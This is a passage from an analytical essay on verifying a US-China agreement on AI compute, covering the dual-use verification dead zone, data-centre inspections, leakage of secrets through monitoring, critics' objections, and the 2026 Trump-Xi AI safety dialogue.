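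The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military use is hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

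| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Outside intelligence or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 weapon technologies, which made 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They found strong support in 23 cases, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in five. The theory would probably do less well at predicting new agreements, because they graded the cases themselves and already knew the outcomes.

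Satellites show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what each Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s armies and businesses both relied on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Moscow wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could disclose information that would create "an unacceptable risk".

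Vaynman and Volpe also put military AI in the dead zone, because software gives little outward sign of its purpose and an inspector who could read the code might learn about many other weapons and products. They don't rate data centres, because their study excludes things that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors.

A data centre's place in the table depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits total compute, inspectors don't have to separate civilian chips from military ones, because both count. They only have to recognise data centres, which they can already do from satellite images for most large ones. Data centres would then resemble warships, which are easy to identify but whose owners don't want strangers on board. If the agreement limits AI research or military use instead, data centres fall in the dead zone, because the same racks can switch from permitted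 to forbidden work within hours and a close inspection might expose all the companies, government departments and armed forces that use them. A balanced-growth agreement would therefore have much better prospects if it counted chips than if it regulated their use, even though a chip count leaves out software.

Governments can sometimes move a technology out of the dead zone, or at least make its military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. When Washington proposed a freeze on missiles in the 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from their own well-known sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the SALT talks, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, though both probably helped.

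The AI equivalent would be to put military, research and commercial work in separate data centres, so that inspectors could examine one kind closely and stay out of the others. But an adversary could use a list of military data centres to choose targets.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that new technology doesn't always help, even when it lets a state verify more without sending people inside sensitive buildings, because information that helps to monitor an agreement can also give a rival a military advantage. Daley takes this argument further for AI, considering an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. This is a weaker agreement than balanced growth, because it gives warning of a rival's progress without limiting it.

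Even checking a declaration would reveal a lot. An inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work. A long series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI would be good at combining such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. The inspected country would also have to worry about what its rival might extract from the stored data with better AI in ten years.

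Daley therefore expects a feedback loop. A country that fears this kind of analysis releases less data, so its rival is less certain that the country is complying. The rival improves its analysis to compensate, which makes the country more afraid to release data, and the rival then asks for more access. In this way, a better monitoring system can leave less room for an agreement.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The inspection system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they come across. It should also let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory did something like this, and the secure facilities that report only "pass" or "fail" on a data centre's work are meant to do the same. Daley wants engineers to test how much such systems leak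 when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other information. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state. Filterability also can't limit what spies and satellites find out separately.

Secrets are harder to filter out under a balanced-growth agreement, because the evidence of compliance is itself secret. Suppose the larger power has 6 million H100-equivalents and learns from a trusted system only that its rival's share is within one percentage point of the agreed 40%. It can then work out that its rival has between 3.84 million and 4.17 million, an estimate accurate to within about 4%. The parties can still hide which companies own the chips, what they are computing and, for some sites, where they are. But any power that signs has to accept that its rival will know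 its approximate strength, as the United States and Russia did when they exchanged missile counts.

### Who decides how much is enough?

No technical test can determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley draws this lesson from Nancy Gallagher, who found in her history of nuclear verification that governments settle what counts as "adequate" through politics. Technical evidence rules out some claims, because instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks. Within what the evidence allows, officials decide how much risk to take, as they did in the 1963 dispute over inspections.

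Two honest governments could accept the same engineers' estimate of how often a monitoring system catches cheating and still disagree about whether it is good enough. In the earlier calculations, the detection rate needed per period rose from 11% to 36% as the prize for winning the race grew. A system with a 24% chance of catching a cheat each period would therefore seem more than adequate to an official who expects AI to resemble past technologies, but far too weak to one who expects it to decide everything.

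Opponents can also exploit this uncertainty. Daley expects arguments over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run that a developer splits across several sites. Some objections will expose real defects, but opponents will raise others to kill the agreement by demanding a standard that nobody can meet. As a partial defence, he proposes that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who is paying for the tests and let independent teams repeat them. A panel that both sides trust could examine the most sensitive results and publish only its conclusions and the margins of error.

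Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher, whom they count among the scholars who regard domestic politics as the most important obstacle to arms control. In their view, domestic fights over verification are bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe, so that neither side will accept inspections close enough to satisfy the other's hawks. The history of the comprehensive test ban favours Gallagher, since monitoring improved enormously and the treaty still hasn't entered into force. The INF Treaty gives more support to Coe and Vaynman, because better-designed inspections helped produce a deal, though Soviet leaders also had to make the political decision to overrule their own generals.

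### The case against trying

Some critics think this effort would be wasted on China. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, claim that China favours arms control for AI partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored the rules. They add that China is behind in leading AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any rules that slowed everyone else down.

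They also argue that treating AI as a kind of weapon is a mistake, because it is a general-purpose technology and countries compete in it through their industrial base: chips, factories, skilled people and energy. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), written for the same institute, argues more broadly that meaningful arms control is impossible because Washington wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to change it.

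The claim about Chinese intentions is hard to test. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes mostly from trade agreements and industrial policy, and their examples of cheating on arms control come from Germany and the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that bad intentions matter less than they seem to, because a state that would like to cheat has no reason to try if monitoring is good enough. A rival's intention to cheat is therefore a reason to demand better monitoring before signing, and a reason to refuse an agreement only if such monitoring is unavailable or would reveal too much.

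Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles are a more serious objection. Other governments knew about them and did nothing. Dodge and Hochberg blame a lack of political will, which satellites or a chip register would not have fixed. A balanced-growth agreement would depend less on collective action, because the power harmed by a violation could respond by itself. That power would still have to be willing to pay for a response, though, and Congress didn't build enough ships to preserve the naval ratio even when it was free to.

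Dodge and Hochberg also warn that a party that cheats learns more from an agreement than an honest one does, because it sees the other side's permitted systems and hides its own forbidden ones. This is another example of the transparency-security trade-off, and a good reason to insist on equal access and to be careful about what inspectors can see.

The argument about the industrial base is weaker against balanced growth than against a ban on AI weapons, because the agreement would measure the sort of inputs that Dodge and Hochberg list, whether or not anyone calls them weapons. But to measure them, inspectors would have to count a nation's chips, power stations and robot factories, which would reveal far more about its economy than counting missile silos.

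### Why would the leader agree?

Daley argues that the leading power may resist being observed even if nobody intends to cheat. If a large lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has little reason to let its rival watch, because early warning would help the rival respond and so reduce the value of the lead.

In Forethought's toy example, which values outcomes on a logarithmic scale, an even split is worth about 3.7 to each power. If both think the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 3.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the laggard. The leader therefore gains only 0.5 by signing the agreement, while the laggard gains 2.9. A modest loss of secrets from being observed could cancel the leader's gain and leave most of the laggard's intact.

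A power that is ahead may still have reasons to agree. Daley thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. The leader would then also want to know if its rival was about to overtake it. American control over the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment may not last, either. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that such advantages last between five and ten years. They take this as a reason to use export controls while the controls still work, but it also means that Washington could probably get better terms now than in ten years.

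A state that lets others watch may also be safer from attack. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use International Atomic Energy Agency visits for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also recognised that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. Inspections could similarly protect a leading AI power by keeping its rival's suspicion below the level at which a preventive war seems worthwhile. The comparison is imperfect because West Germany was giving up a weapon, while the leader under balanced growth would keep its lead and continue to grow.

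The power that is ahead may also have fewer secrets to lose. During the Cold War, the United States tended to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them, partly because American society was already more open. Today, permits and company reports reveal a great deal about American data centres, so Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from mutual inspections, at least about chips and buildings. The most valuable American secrets are in the AI companies' models and research, where inspections would do more harm to American interests. Washington might therefore accept checks on hardware more readily than checks on software, and Beijing the reverse.

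Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying. Both powers would have to trust it to report violations honestly and keep their secrets. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be independent, but the CIA used their visits to gather intelligence, and Beijing would fear the same.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed to?

In September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for AI far beyond human ability.

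On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that in the dialogue the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to preserve human control, and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

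Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording is less specific than Bessent's account and doesn't mention military decisions. The Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

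An understanding about military decisions limits behaviour instead of capability. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for technologies in the dead zone, because states can judge an action by its effects without inspecting the technology. They acknowledge that a state can respond only after the damage is done. Human control would be hard to check even afterwards, since a missile strike looks much the same whether an officer or a computer chose the target. The understanding might still reduce the risk of an accidental war, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was growing.

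The plans Bessent described don't include inspections, chip declarations or data on each other's data centres. A channel for incidents also depends on each country choosing to report its own. New START, by contrast, made each side report routine movements of its weapons.

Neither government's reported position includes an offer to slow AI down. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) on the news aggregator Head Topics. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke about security and human control, both of which China could pursue while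 still trying to catch up.

Washington is also still trying to widen its lead. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times reports that the United States had announced new export controls only days before the meeting, and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. A balanced-growth agreement would require Washington to accept a fixed ratio, and probably to relax some of these controls if China couldn't maintain its share without foreign chips.

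The planned exchanges on testing models could still help by bringing together technical experts from both countries. Daley suggests that government agencies, AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists start by testing what different monitoring systems can detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. At first, the two countries could run these tests separately or through unofficial groups and compare the results, without admitting foreign inspectors. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to repeat the two decades of joint testing that preceded the nuclear test ban treaty, and recommends short rounds that the participants can revise as the technology changes.
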